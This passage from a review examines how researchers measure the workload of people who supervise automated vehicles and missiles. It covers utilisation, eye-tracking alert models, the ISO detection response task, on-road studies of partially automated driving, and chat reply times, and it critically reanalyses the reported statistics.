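Hart studied low workload. Thirty-nine people took part, three to a room, but software failures spoiled the data from nine of them. For four hours, each participant supervised four simulated vehicles: two UAVs, an unmanned boat and an armed UAV. The vehicles planned their own routes with a computer's help. Participants could send them to search particular places, and had to identify any targets the vehicles found and approve strikes on hostile ones.

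An earlier experiment with the same simulator aimed for 70 per cent utilisation in ten-minute sessions. Hart slowed the vehicles to a tenth of their former speed and limited new targets to one an hour. The computer prompted participants to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. They had magazines, snacks, their own phones and internet access on a second screen. The best performer would win a $250 gift card.

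Hart expected utilisation of about 15, 10 and 5 per cent in the groups prompted every 10, 20 and 30 minutes. The work the system required took up only 2.4, 1.7 and 1.6 per cent of their time. Total utilisation nevertheless averaged 11.4 per cent, and the groups did not differ significantly. Over four hours, the job required about four and a half minutes of activity, but participants were active for about 27 minutes. On average, they created about 180 search tasks and reviewed the plan about 190 times without any prompt.

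Hart concludes that people drift towards a common level of activity whatever the job requires, and that they crave at least a moderate workload. Participants did do much more than they had to, but the evidence for a common level is thin because the job required almost the same amount of work from each group. Required utilisation differed by only 0.8 percentage points, or two minutes in four hours, between the most and least frequently prompted groups, while total utilisation had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. With 30 people in three groups, individual differences would almost certainly have hidden a difference that small.

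The earlier experiment somewhat supports the idea that people add to their own work when they have little to do. When the computer prompted participants to replan only every two minutes, even those who otherwise followed its prompts replanned more often than that. Those sessions lasted ten minutes, so hours of boredom can't explain the extra replanning.

According to the video, participants were distracted for 44 per cent of the time, on average. Directed attention took up 34 per cent and divided attention 22. Distraction took up less than half the time, although Hart describes it as the majority, and the difference between distracted and directed time was not statistically reliable. Most of the distraction was reading, homework, email and phones. Directed attention fell by 13 percentage points from the first hour to the second, and in the third hour it was about 20 points below its first-hour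 level.

Busier participants did better at finding and destroying targets but worse at tracking them. Hart scored target-finding from 0 to 4 by how many targets a participant found and how quickly. Each extra percentage point of utilisation was associated with an improvement of 0.04 in this score and of 0.09 in the score for destroying hostile targets, which ran from 0 to 2. Utilisation alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in target-finding. Each extra point was also associated with a drop of 0.64 percentage points in the share of time for which the vehicles kept track of targets, although this share was high for nearly everyone and averaged 97 per cent. Participants who were more active also gave less accurate answers to chat questions about the mission.

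Hart explains the tracking result by suggesting that the software did most of the tracking by itself, and each intervention by the participant delayed it. That is plausible, but active participants may also have found their targets earlier and so had more time to lose them. The extra searches may have directly helped participants find targets, or the keenest participants may have been both more active and more watchful.

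The thesis is not quite consistent about the shape of the curve at low workload. Hart concludes that the inverted U does not hold for this kind of supervision, but acknowledges in the results that the design neither confirmed nor disconfirmed it, because the three groups ended up equally busy. The conclusion relies on a comparison with the earlier experiment, in which utilisation ranged from 30 to 70 per cent. Both the best and the worst scores came from the four-hour sessions. But those sessions also had slower vehicles and fewer targets, and they lasted 24 times as long, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of low workload. It does suggest that results become less predictable when people have little to do.

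### Work that operators choose for themselves

These participants spent about five times as long on work they chose to do as on work the system required. Measured utilisation is the sum of the two, so it overstates the demands of the job. The same would be true for the people who kept correcting the routes of two robots.

Total utilisation, the sum of required and optional work, can also hide changes in demand. If required work rises from 10 to 30 per cent of the time and the operator cuts optional checking by 20 percentage points, total utilisation stays the same although the demand has tripled. In the lower part of the range, a steady reading can therefore accompany a large increase in taskload. Utilisation becomes a better guide once the operator has no optional work left to give up, but by then an overload may be close.

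Keeping separate records of required and self-chosen work, as Hart did, deals with part of this, but the rule for deciding which work is required is debatable. Hart counted a search as required only if the command centre had asked for it. Yet the mission was to find targets quickly, and people who searched more found them faster, so some of the searches that nobody had asked for were useful. Required time also depends on the person. Given the same schedule of prompts, a participant who took longer over each task or found more targets had more required work.

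Busy time also doesn't measure how closely someone was watching. Total utilisation and directed attention had a correlation of 0.43, so much of the variation in one was unrelated to the other. The two best performers were both busy for 15 per cent of the time, but the top performer was distracted for 12 per cent of the session and the runner-up for 37 per cent. Much of the runner-up's distraction was a two-hour political argument, during which he turned back to the simulation about 42 times an hour. Another of the top eight was distracted for 69 per cent of the time and busy for only 9 per cent. Frequent short looks seem to have been enough for this mission, in which almost nothing happened quickly, but they might not be enough for an engine failure.

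### Counting where operators look

Tracking where the operator looks is one way to include attention in the record. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) does this with a model that uses components of fan-out but predicts from moment to moment whether the operator is about to miss a particular danger.

In the simulation, the operator sent drones to targets and steered them around hazard areas, which damaged any drone that flew through them. Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, explain how the model worked in a version with five drones and 18 hazards. From the moment a drone's path crossed a hazard, the model used three quantities:

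- how long the operator took to look at the objects involved
- how many times the operator's eyes settled on irrelevant objects
- how much time there was between the path first crossing the hazard and the drone reaching it

The time taken to look represents waiting caused by poor allocation of attention, the looks elsewhere represent waiting in a queue, and the time available represents neglect time. The model combined these three measures into a probability that the drone would be damaged and updated it every half-second. When the probability was high enough, the hazard flashed blue.

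Breslow and colleagues found that these alerts halved the damage rate compared with no alerts. They also reported that the model generalised well to variants of the task.

Suppose that in the invented ten-minute record the operator spent all 240 seconds at the map looking at three drones while the fourth headed for a storm. Such a model would raise its estimate of the risk to the fourth drone, whereas utilisation, under any of the three counts, would be the same whichever drone the operator watched. But the model needs a known danger and a deadline. It can estimate whether an operator will deal with this storm in time, but it gives no figure for spare capacity in general or for an engine failure that comes without warning.

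It isn't clear how much the eye tracking contributed to the reduction in damage. Gartenberg and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments with students. One had 22 people in the analysis. Half of them got the usual alerts, and the others saw a random hazard flash whenever the model triggered an alert. On average, drones were damaged 1.9 times with the usual alerts and 4.0 times with the random ones. The alerts therefore have to point to the right place, though the random flashes may also have done harm by drawing people's eyes away.

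The other experiment, with 45 people, was a tougher test because it compared the model with a simple alarm that flashed as soon as any drone's path crossed a hazard and needed no eye tracker. Damage averaged 3.8 incidents with the model and 2.7 with the simple alarm. The difference was not significant, and given the uncertainty, either could be somewhat better. The experiment gives no evidence that knowing where people looked prevented more damage than an ordinary early warning. Eye tracking also caused a practical problem, as Gartenberg and colleagues had to discard the data of 14 of the 81 participants across the two experiments because the equipment failed or tracked their eyes poorly.

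The timing of the alerts affected how people failed. On average, the simple alarm came 41 seconds before possible damage and the model's alert came 27 seconds before. With the simple alarm, participants looked at the drone in danger and then turned to another problem about 12 times on average, compared with 5 times with the model's alert. A larger share of their failures also came from not returning to the drone in time, which Gartenberg and colleagues attributed to forgetting or poor planning. With the model's alert, there were signs that more failures came from never looking at the drone. An eye tracker can directly detect that someone never looked at the drone, but it can't detect that they looked and then forgot it.

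## Reaction times to added signals

Researchers can probe how much mental capacity operators have left while they work by giving them a secondary task and timing their responses to an added signal. This measures spare capacity more directly than eye trackers and activity logs, which record what operators look at and do.

### From slower responses to spare capacity

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a new map display leaves the operator with more spare capacity than the old one. With the dual-task method, the test has four steps:

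1. The researcher tells the operator that the drones come first and that nothing else may hold them up.
2. The operator gets an added task that is easy on its own, such as pressing a button at each buzz.
3. The researcher times the presses in a baseline condition, here with no drones to supervise, and then with each display.
4. The researcher subtracts the baseline time and reads the remaining delay as lost spare capacity.

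If the presses take 400 ms in the baseline condition, 550 ms with the old display and 480 ms with the new one, the old display slows them by 150 ms and the new one by 80 ms. The new display therefore appears to leave more capacity free. The figures only rank the displays, though, because nobody knows how many milliseconds of slowing correspond to half of an operator's capacity.

This reasoning depends on operators sticking to the priorities in step 1. If they treat the buzz as urgent, their presses stay fast while the drones wait, and the workload looks lower than it is. The usual check is to compare performance on the primary task with and without the added task. This check is weak for supervisors because the drones mostly fly well whether or not the operator is paying attention. It works better with measures that depend on the operator, such as how long requests wait.

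The two tasks must also compete for the same capacity, so reaction times to a sound may not reflect the load of watching video. Reaction times can also overstate mental load, because an operator who needs the same hand for both tasks may respond late despite having plenty of mental capacity left.

Practice changes performance on both tasks. If everyone tries the old display first, their growing familiarity with the drones and the button makes the new one look better than it is, so researchers usually have half the participants start with each display. Practice may also change how people divide their attention. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, a 2026 experiment on semi-automated driving, one effect appeared only after participants had some practice. The paper cites earlier hints that people redistribute mental resources between two tasks as they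 practise, but leaves open whether this happens on real roads. Results from beginners may therefore not apply to experienced operators.

Finally, the subtraction treats total capacity as fixed. If capacity shrinks when there is little to do, as the theory of malleable resources holds, people can respond to the signals more slowly because the work is too easy. This possibility accounts for most of the difficulty in interpreting studies of supervisors.

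### The detection response task

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016), or ISO 17488, is the international standard for the detection response task. The signal is a red light on a stalk attached to the participant's head, a light in the forward view, or a vibration from a small device on the body. It lasts at most one second and stops when the participant presses the button. The next signal starts 3 to 5 seconds after the last one started, with every interval in that range equally likely, so participants can't time their presses in advance. They get an average of 15 signals a minute.

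A press 100 to 2,500 ms after the start of the signal counts as a valid response, or hit. A faster press is premature and was probably a guess. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, cite a 1940 experiment in which reaction times to a tone got shorter as the tone got louder, but levelled off at about 109 ms. If no valid press comes within 2,500 ms, the signal counts as a miss. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of signals, leaving out signals with premature responses.

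ISO defines reaction time (which it calls response time) only for hits, so misses do not enter the average. If an operator misses 2 of 20 signals and responds to the other 18 in 600 ms on average, the hit rate is 90 per cent and the mean reaction time is 600 ms. If the researcher instead scores each miss as 2,500 ms, the mean is (18 × 600 + 2 × 2,500) / 20 = 790 ms.

Leaving out misses can even make a decline look like an improvement. If the operator had answered those two signals after 2,400 ms, they would have counted as hits and the mean would have been 780 ms. If the answers had come after 2,600 ms, they would have counted as misses and the mean would have dropped to 600 ms. Reaction times from the DRT therefore mean little without the hit rate. Scoring misses as 2,500 ms avoids this problem, but the result then depends heavily on an arbitrary cut-off.

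Very late presses can also be matched to the wrong signal. If the second signal comes 3 seconds after the first, a press 3.2 seconds after the first counts as a hit on the second, with a reaction time of 200 ms.

Reaction times also depend on the signal. Stojmenova and Sodnik report that people respond fastest to sounds, then to vibrations, and slowest to lights, and that a stronger signal shortens the baseline time. Comparing raw reaction times from studies with different equipment is therefore unreliable. It is better to compare how much people slowed relative to each study's own baseline, though this can also depend on the signal.

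ISO's account of mental capacity is a compromise between single-pool and multiple-resource theories. It treats the eyes, ears and hands as separate resources, but planning, decision-making and other deliberate control as one limited resource not tied to any sense. On this view, reaction times to a vibration can reflect the load of a purely visual task if that task requires deliberate control. ISO warns against relying on the detection response task (DRT) when the other task requires at least one manual input per second, because participants may press late only because their hands are busy. For most supervisors, this will matter only during short bursts of typing or clicking.

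In *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment* (2024), Remigereau, Darses and colleagues found that the DRT is also sensitive outside cars. Their simulation imitates the work of an infantry squad leader, with tasks such as spotting changes on a map and remembering radio messages. The settings meant to make each task harder raised the load, as measured by the DRT and a questionnaire. But these tasks kept people occupied, while a supervisor may have nothing to do for minutes.

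Most studies of automation use the DRT for more than ISO designed it to measure. The standard covers the load of things people do while driving, such as talking on the phone, and the baseline is driving with the DRT but without the phone call. It does not cover the demands of controlling the car itself, although it allows researchers to adapt the method for them. Comparing manual with automated driving requires such an adaptation, because the driving itself changes between the two conditions. The standard's rule that slower responses mean a higher load is much less certain to hold in that comparison.

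ISO also cautions that the DRT does not directly measure crash risk. Watching a pedestrian for several seconds may take little thought, so a driver could keep pressing the button quickly while looking away from the road. DRT signals are also frequent and expected, so a fast response to one does not show that an operator is ready for a rare event, such as the first engine failure in a month.

### Slower uptake or more caution

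Evidence-accumulation models divide a reaction time into parts. In a simple model of a one-button task, the person takes in noisy evidence that a signal has come on until the total reaches a threshold, and then presses. Sensing the signal and moving the finger take some additional time. The average is:

reaction time = threshold / rate of uptake + time for sensing and moving

With a threshold of 60 units, an uptake of 200 units a second, and 200 ms for sensing and moving, the average reaction time is 300 + 200 = 500 ms. A second demanding task could raise this to 600 ms by slowing the uptake to 150 units a second or by raising the threshold to 80 units.

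If the other task had taken capacity away from noticing the signal, the operator would be expected to take in information about it more slowly. With a higher threshold, the operator takes in information as fast as before but waits for more of it before pressing, perhaps out of caution in a demanding situation. This is a change of strategy that may leave the operator with as much spare capacity as before. If so, the usual interpretation of the DRT overstates the workload.

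Researchers can tell these explanations apart by the spread of the reaction times, but not by the average. In this model, the variance of the decision time is proportional to the threshold divided by the cube of the uptake rate. Slowing the uptake from 200 to 150 therefore increases the standard deviation by 54 per cent, while raising the threshold from 60 to 80 increases it by only 15 per cent. Slow uptake also produces more very late responses, so a researcher who discards misses loses some of the best evidence for slow uptake.

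Two studies that fitted such models to DRT data from driving tasks came to different conclusions. In 2017, Tillman, Strayer, Eidels and Heathcote had drivers in a simulator talk to a passenger, and in their model a higher threshold explained the slower presses. In 2019, Castro, Strayer, Matzke and Heathcote had people count backwards in threes, and found both slower uptake and a higher threshold. Counting backwards may take more capacity than conversation, which could explain the difference. Neither experiment involved supervising automation, and the simple model does not account for an operator whose attention has wandered. Occasional lapses would produce some very late presses, which could make uptake appear slow when the model is fitted.

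### Drivers who supervise partial automation

Cars with partial automation (Level 2) steer and control their own speed while the driver watches, ready to take over at any moment. These drivers supervise an automated system, and researchers have given them the detection response task (DRT) on real highways.

Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, tested 71 drivers who had never used partial automation. They drove a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo on two highways in Utah, both by hand and with the automation on. Each drive included 18 minutes of the DRT, with a vibrating device on the left upper arm. The researchers told drivers to put safe driving first. Mean reaction times, in milliseconds, were as follows:

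| Car | Ages 21–42, manual | Ages 21–42, automated | Ages 43–64, manual | Ages 43–64, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillac | 437 | 459 | 498 | 506 |
| Nissan | 443 | 463 | 495 | 529 |
| Tesla | 455 | 468 | 498 | 508 |
| Volvo | 480 | 489 | 523 | 518 |

Responses were slower with automation in seven of the eight comparisons. The average difference across all eight was 14 ms, or about 3 per cent, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Judging from the reported test, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 3 ms faster to 30 ms slower. Heart rate and its variability did not differ significantly either, and neither did any measure in a smaller pilot study with 28 drivers and three cars.

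Lohani and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. Its value of 0.0002 counted as extreme evidence that automation made no difference, but this claim is too strong. Their larger model included automation along with all its interactions with age and type of car, so the Bayes factor is evidence against that whole set of effects. It is much weaker evidence against a small slowing common to all drivers, which the data do not rule out.

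The analysis covered only reaction times, because the hit rates, 96 per cent in manual driving and 95 per cent with automation, left too little variation to analyse. However, scoring each miss as 2,500 ms would increase the average difference from 14 ms to about 33 ms, although this estimate is rough because the hit rates are rounded. The result is evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence that there is no effect.

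Other on-road studies have found clearer slowing. *Underload on the Road*, a 2021 review, describes a highway experiment in which drivers responded more slowly to vibrations with partial automation than without it, and even more slowly in the second half of the automated drive. Lohani and colleagues found no significant effect of time, but their drivers were new to the technology and took a break after each drive of about 20 minutes.

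Experience with automation may well matter. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, tested drivers new to automation before and after they spent six to eight weeks commuting in a partially automated car. In a journal article on this experiment, *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0*, McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024) report that 30 drivers took part. Strayer and colleagues conclude from the behavioural results that drivers at first paid more attention to the road with automation than without it. After practice, their attention during automated driving had decreased significantly on the simpler highway. Recordings of brain activity showed no sign of a decrease in attention or workload.

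During the weeks of commuting, drivers had the automation on more than 70 per cent of the time. They did more and more things unrelated to driving, but the increase was similar in manual driving. Some of the loss of attention may therefore come from getting used to the car or the route.

In *Mental workload accumulation effect of mobile phone distraction in L2 autopilot mode*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) used the DRT, pupil size and brain activity to compare workload in manual and Level 2 driving during phone conversations. The longer people drove, the more similar their workload became in the two modes, whether the conversation was simple or complex, so a difference at the start of a drive may not last.

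### Overload, underload or close attention to the road

Researchers disagree about what slower responses mean, even when the slowing is clear. *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (Biondi, 2024) describes studies that found slower DRT responses with partial automation but interpreted them in opposite ways. Biondi took the slower responses in his team's on-road study as a sign of low workload and fading vigilance. Other researchers took the same kind of result as a sign that monitoring the automation adds to the driver's workload. Biondi considers both interpretations equally defensible if the DRT is the only evidence.

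Slow responses to added signals can reflect sleepiness as well as mental effort. Sleep researchers use a similar test, the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people press a button in response to signals that come every 2 to 10 seconds. People do nothing else during the test, which usually lasts ten minutes, and researchers treat slow responses as a sign of sleepiness. When a driver responds to similar signals while supervising a car, slow responses are treated as a sign of mental effort, although sleepiness is at least as plausible an explanation on a long, empty highway.

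Slow responses can also be a good sign. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drivers Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* treats DRT results as a sign of how much attention drivers invest in driving, so drivers who watch the automation closely should be slow to press the button. Strayer and colleagues probably used the same reasoning when they concluded that beginners paid more attention to the road. If so, faster presses after weeks of practice would mean that drivers had begun to neglect the road. A researcher looking for underload would interpret the same change as a recovery from it.

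A single comparison of manual and automated driving on one road can't distinguish between these interpretations, but varying the traffic could in principle help. If monitoring already overloads the drivers, heavier traffic should slow their presses further, whereas bored drivers should become more alert and press faster, at least at first.

Biondi recommends adding other measures, such as ratings or brain activity, and looking for evidence against the favoured explanation as well as for it. This is sensible, but the added measures can be ambiguous too. One study he describes found more alpha activity, a brain rhythm he associates with relaxation, and concluded that the drivers were drowsy. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, associate more alpha activity with greater workload as well as with fatigue. An increase in alpha activity therefore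 does little to show whether a slow button press reflects high workload or fatigue.

Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis is the most comprehensive recent comparison of manual and partially automated driving. It covers 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. It found no significant difference in mental workload between the two. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on.

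The null result for workload is hard to interpret because the analysis combines ratings, physiological measures and detection tasks. It also follows the ISO rule that slower DRT responses mean higher workload. If boredom slowed responses in some of the studies, the analysis counts their low workload as high, and real effects in opposite directions could cancel out. The increase in glances away from the road suggests that automation changes drivers' behaviour even if average workload stays the same.

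Objective measures and ratings of workload can give different results. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, a study based on interviews with Tesla drivers, reports that Stapel and colleagues (2019) found higher objective workload when drivers actively monitored the automation. Rated workload fell, but only among drivers with experience of automation. Those drivers may have noticed that they had less to do, but not how much effort it took to keep watching.

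### When the added task changes the job

The DRT is itself a task, so it can change the workload it is supposed to measure. To find out how much, Stojmenova and Sodnik had people drive at a steady 130 km/h on a simulated highway, with and without a memory task, and with a light, a vibration, a sound or no signal. Drivers kept the same average speed in all conditions. Their acceleration varied more with any of the three signals, and their speed varied more with the light and the vibration. They also took significantly longer to do the memory task when they had to respond to signals.

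Pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, did not change significantly. Stojmenova and Sodnik conclude from this that the DRT adds no cognitive load. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the longer times for the memory task, and a lack of significant change in one measure is weak evidence of no effect. Biondi, who worked on a separate 2021 study of the question, says the DRT has some effect on workload but considers its interference with the primary task minimal, especially in the real world.

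A small slowdown can still matter to someone who supervises several vehicles. Suppose the DRT lengthens each request from 20 to 22 seconds. At 2.4 requests a minute, utilisation rises from 80 to 88 per cent and the mean wait, by the queueing formula, rises from 80 to about 161 seconds. The researcher would then be measuring an operator who is considerably busier than one working without the DRT.

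In a long, dull watch, the added task may instead keep the operator awake. In *Boring but demanding*, a study of partially automated driving, Mishler and Chen (2023) found that drivers' vigilance declined less if they occasionally did a task unrelated to driving than if they did a driving-related task or none. Mishler and Chen suggest short, infrequent breaks of this kind as a remedy. Adding such a task to measure boredom may therefore reduce it.

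The US Army tested an added task as a way to help drone operators stay vigilant. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) had 22 soldiers, not specifically drone operators, do a four-hour simulated mission on each of two days. The soldiers watched a map and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when a threat appeared. These events occurred 4 times a minute for two hours and 19 times a minute for another two hours. On the first day, accuracy with 4 events a minute averaged about 92 per cent in the first 15 minutes, 88 per cent in the next 15 and roughly 80 per cent after that. With 19 events a minute, it averaged about 91 per cent over the two hours and did not decline significantly.

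The reaction times from that day cannot be used to compare the two conditions, because the text contradicts the reported averages. Kelley and colleagues write that responses were slower with fewer events, but they give averages of 1,051 ms for the quiet condition and 1,449 ms for the busy one.

On the second day, one group also had to keep the drone's camera on a target by hand, another had been exposed to bright blue-green light, and a control group got neither. Only 20 soldiers provided usable data, in two groups of five and one of ten. During the quiet hours, the camera group's accuracy seemed to decline much like the control group's, then rose in the last 15 minutes. The overall pattern over time differed significantly between the groups, but no individual comparison was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Kelley and colleagues call the data on the remedies inconclusive.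 Continuously steering a camera is also far more work than pressing a button in the DRT, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether the DRT keeps people alert.

The first day's results give more reason for concern about the DRT. It adds about 15 signals a minute, which would bring the quiet condition from 4 events a minute to 19, the rate at which the soldiers stayed accurate that day. The effect would probably be smaller with the DRT, because pressing a button takes less thought than deciding about a map symbol. Even at 19 events a minute, accuracy declined on the second day. But running the DRT throughout a quiet shift could easily mean that the shift is no longer quiet.

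The presses also take up time. At half a second each, 15 responses a minute take up 12.5 per cent of the operator's time, whereas the participants in Hart's four-hour study were busy for only 11.4 per cent of the time in total. Using messages that are already part of the job, such as chat requests, as the signals adds less artificial work.

A researcher could disturb the watch much less by running the DRT for just two minutes in every hour. But the first buzz may make an inattentive operator alert again, and the other 29 or so reaction times would then be those of an alert operator. The response to the first buzz is probably the most informative, but single reaction times vary a great deal.

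## Reaction times to messages built into the job

Many supervisors already exchange text messages with colleagues and superiors while they work. If a researcher sends some of those messages and times the replies, answering them becomes an embedded secondary task. It serves the same purpose as the DRT without adding anything unrelated to the operator's job.

### What embedding gains and loses

In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, Cummings (2004) explains why she used chat to measure the workload of people supervising missiles. Older secondary tasks, such as tapping or estimating time, can intrude on the work and make a test unrealistic. Navy ships already used chat, so sailors in a simulator would find it normal to answer messages, and the results should apply better to real operations. Operators are also probably less likely to ignore a question from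 a superior than a buzzer whose purpose they don't see.

In return, the researcher gives up some control, including over how often signals arrive. The DRT produces about 225 reaction times in 15 minutes. One message a minute produces 15, so the average is nearly four times as uncertain, even if individual reaction times vary no more than in the DRT. The researcher can send more messages, but on a quiet shift frequent questions are as artificial as a buzzer.

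Messages also differ in difficulty. "Have you seen the weather report?" needs only a yes or no, while "Which drone could reach the harbour first?" requires checking the map. Researchers also find it harder to set the priority of a message than the priority of a buzz. They can tell operators to answer chat last, but operators who have learned to answer commanders promptly may not follow that instruction.

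When to stop timing is also less obvious. Reaction time could run from the appearance of the message until the operator opens it. Reply time runs until the operator finishes the answer, so it also includes reading the question, finding the answer and entering it. Two operators who open a message equally fast can have very different reply times if one types slowly.

### Chat questions for missile supervisors

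An operator could send the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile to a new target in flight, which was not possible with earlier versions of the Tomahawk. Cummings and Guerlain simulated the operator's job with 42 Navy personnel, who supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. The 70 per cent threshold for busy time comes from the same experiment.

Participants had two screens. One showed a map of missiles and targets, with a time bar for launches, impacts and remaining fuel. The other had a table for comparing the missiles that could still be redirected, and a chat box. Some chat messages contained background information or routine reports from the missiles. Others, called action messages, required participants to act or report back to a superior.

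The researchers sent questions as action messages, both in quiet monitoring periods and when a missile needed a new target. Participants had to say, for example, how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time, or which missile they would choose to reach a particular target as soon as possible. The researchers used response time to measure workload and accuracy to measure situation awareness.

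Responses took longer during retargeting than during monitoring. They also took longer in more complex scenarios and with more missiles. Cummings interprets all three results as signs of higher workload, but reports only the direction of the differences, not their size in seconds.

The effect of the number of missiles on reaction time is hard to interpret because extra missiles can also make the questions harder. An operator asked how many missiles will have hit by 07:30 has more to look through with 16 missiles than with 8, so the answer would take longer even if the operator had nothing else to do. To separate this effect from that of workload, a researcher could pause the simulation and time the same questions with 8 and with 16 missiles on the screen.

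The difference between retargeting and monitoring has a simpler explanation. The researchers had told participants to answer chat only when nothing else was happening, so anyone who followed this instruction would answer late during retargeting, even if they had mental capacity left.

Cummings initially found that the accuracy of the answers did not differ significantly with workload. She suggests that the questions or their timing may have been too insensitive, or that the chat itself caused some participants to lose situation awareness. But Cummings and Guerlain found significantly worse situation awareness with 16 missiles in the final analysis, published in 2007, so the earlier null result is weak evidence.

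### When operators put chat first

Many participants answered all their messages first and left urgent retargeting problems waiting, although the researchers had told them repeatedly that retargeting had priority and chat was the least important task. Building the messages into the job was meant to avoid disturbing it, but the messages changed the order in which these participants worked.

To see how this affected performance, Cummings classed participants as "chatty" if they were still responding to an action message ten seconds after notice of a retargeting problem. Chatty participants had lower performance scores, with a correlation of −0.29. The relation remained significant when she accounted for the main experimental conditions. She calls the analysis exploratory because it was not part of the original design.

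A correlation of −0.29 means chattiness accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in performance. The evidence may also be weaker than the reported p-value of 0.008 suggests. With 42 independent observations, a correlation of this size gives a p-value of about 0.06, and it would take about 80 to reach 0.008. The analysis therefore probably included more than one result per person, and these are not independent because results from the same person tend to be alike.

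The relation arises partly because the score combined the speed and accuracy of retargeting decisions. Someone who spent 15 seconds on chat before turning to a missile took 15 seconds longer to decide, even if their thinking was unaffected. That delay matters for the mission, but the correlation doesn't show that chat made anyone's decisions worse. The ten-second rule may also have applied to people who were merely finishing a long answer.

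The larger problem with using reply times to measure workload is that they can rank operators in the wrong order. A participant who dealt with the missile before answering chat replied slowly and looked overloaded, while one who neglected the missile to answer chat replied quickly and seemed to have spare capacity.

### The same workload with different priorities

We can estimate the size of this problem with the simple queueing model. Suppose drone requests arrive at random, take an exponentially distributed time averaging 20 seconds, and keep the operator busy 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a chat message arrives at a random moment, that the operator notices it immediately, and that such messages are so rare and quick to answer that they add almost nothing to utilisation.

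If the operator answers as soon as they finish the current task, the message waits an average of 0.7 × 20 = 14 seconds, the same as an urgent request that goes to the front of the queue.

If the operator answers only when no drone needs anything, the message has to wait for all the work already there. That takes 46.7 seconds on average, which is the mean wait for an ordinary request at this utilisation. New requests arrive in the meantime and also go ahead of the message. Since every second of waiting brings in 0.7 seconds of new work on average, the mean wait, *d*, is:

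*d* = 46.7 + 0.7*d*, and so *d* = 46.7 / 0.3 = 156 seconds

For any mean task time *s* and utilisation *u*, the same steps give *d* = *s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)². With 20-second tasks, the mean reaction times to a message are:

| Utilisation | Answered after the current task | Answered in order of arrival | Answered only when no drone needs anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 s | 20 s | 40 s |
| 60% | 12 s | 30 s | 75 s |
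| 70% | 14 s | 47 s | 156 s |
| 80% | 16 s | 80 s | 400 s |
| 90% | 18 s | 180 s | 1,800 s |

Within each row, the drones' demands and the operator's working speed stay the same, and only the priority the operator gives to chat differs. An operator who interrupts every task to answer, as the operators keenest to chat may have done, would have a wait of zero in all five rows.

The last column is too high for small teams. With four drones, each making at most one request at a time, a similar calculation gives about 49 seconds instead of 156 at 70 per cent utilisation. That is still three and a half times the 14 seconds for an operator who answers after the current task. If every task took exactly 20 seconds, the 14 and 156 seconds would both be halved, so the longer time would still be 11 times the shorter.

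Operators' priorities also affect how well reaction times can distinguish between two designs. If a better display reduces utilisation from 80 to 70 per cent, the mean reaction time falls by 244 seconds for operators who leave chat until last. It falls by only 2 seconds for operators who answer after the current task, and a small experiment would easily miss that difference.

None of these delays comes from slower thinking, because the model does not include it. This is not a problem on the single-channel account, in which spare capacity is just free time. But it means that reaction times to messages and utilisation are not independent evidence. If both rise in a busier condition, the second result may add little to the first.

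### Drone operators with changing workload

Participants in a 2020 drone experiment also kept up their performance on tasks that were meant to be secondary. In *Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload can Improve Multitasking*, Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues had 21 students manage up to 16 simulated drones in four 15-minute sessions. The primary task was to watch the video feeds and press a button when a target appeared in an active feed. Each feed was active for 10 seconds at a time.

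There were three secondary tasks, all typical of the job. In each session, participants had to answer 19 chat messages by choosing one of two replies, reroute drones away from a no-fly zone 18 times, and click on a warning to stop a fuel leak 14 times. The workload came from the number of active feeds:

- in the low session, 3 to 5 feeds were active throughout
- in the high session, 13 to 16 feeds were active throughout
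- in the sudden session, one minute at the low level alternated with two minutes at the high level
- in the gradual session, the number climbed from low to high in steps after 20 seconds at the low level, stayed high for two minutes and then dropped at once

The last two sessions repeated their cycle five times. Devlin and colleagues combined the three secondary tasks in their analysis, so they report no separate reply times for chat. A combined time is hard to interpret because clicking once on a warning takes less work than reading a question or choosing a route.

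Averaged over the sessions, accuracy on the primary task fell from 88 per cent at low workload to 64 per cent at high workload, while accuracy on the secondary tasks fell only from 95 to 94 per cent. A researcher who looked only at secondary-task accuracy would have concluded that the extra feeds took up almost no capacity.

The scoring may explain much of this. Participants earned 100 points for spotting a target and 30 for a correct response to a secondary task, and lost 100 for any failure. The difference between success and failure was therefore 200 points for a target and 130 for a secondary task. But stopping a leak took one click on a visible warning, while finding a target could mean searching 16 video feeds. A drone that flew into the no-fly zone was also lost for the rest of the session, along with any points it might still have earned. Someone seeking a high score could sensibly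 do the secondary tasks first. Devlin and colleagues note that participants kept up with these tasks even at the expense of the primary task.

People did better when the workload changed than when it stayed constant. At high workload, accuracy across all tasks was 73 per cent in the constant session, 82.3 per cent in the session where workload changed gradually and 81.6 per cent in the one where it changed suddenly. People also responded faster to both primary and secondary tasks in the high-workload periods of the changing sessions. Devlin and colleagues suggest that changes in workload prompt people to reconsider how much effort they need and adjust it.

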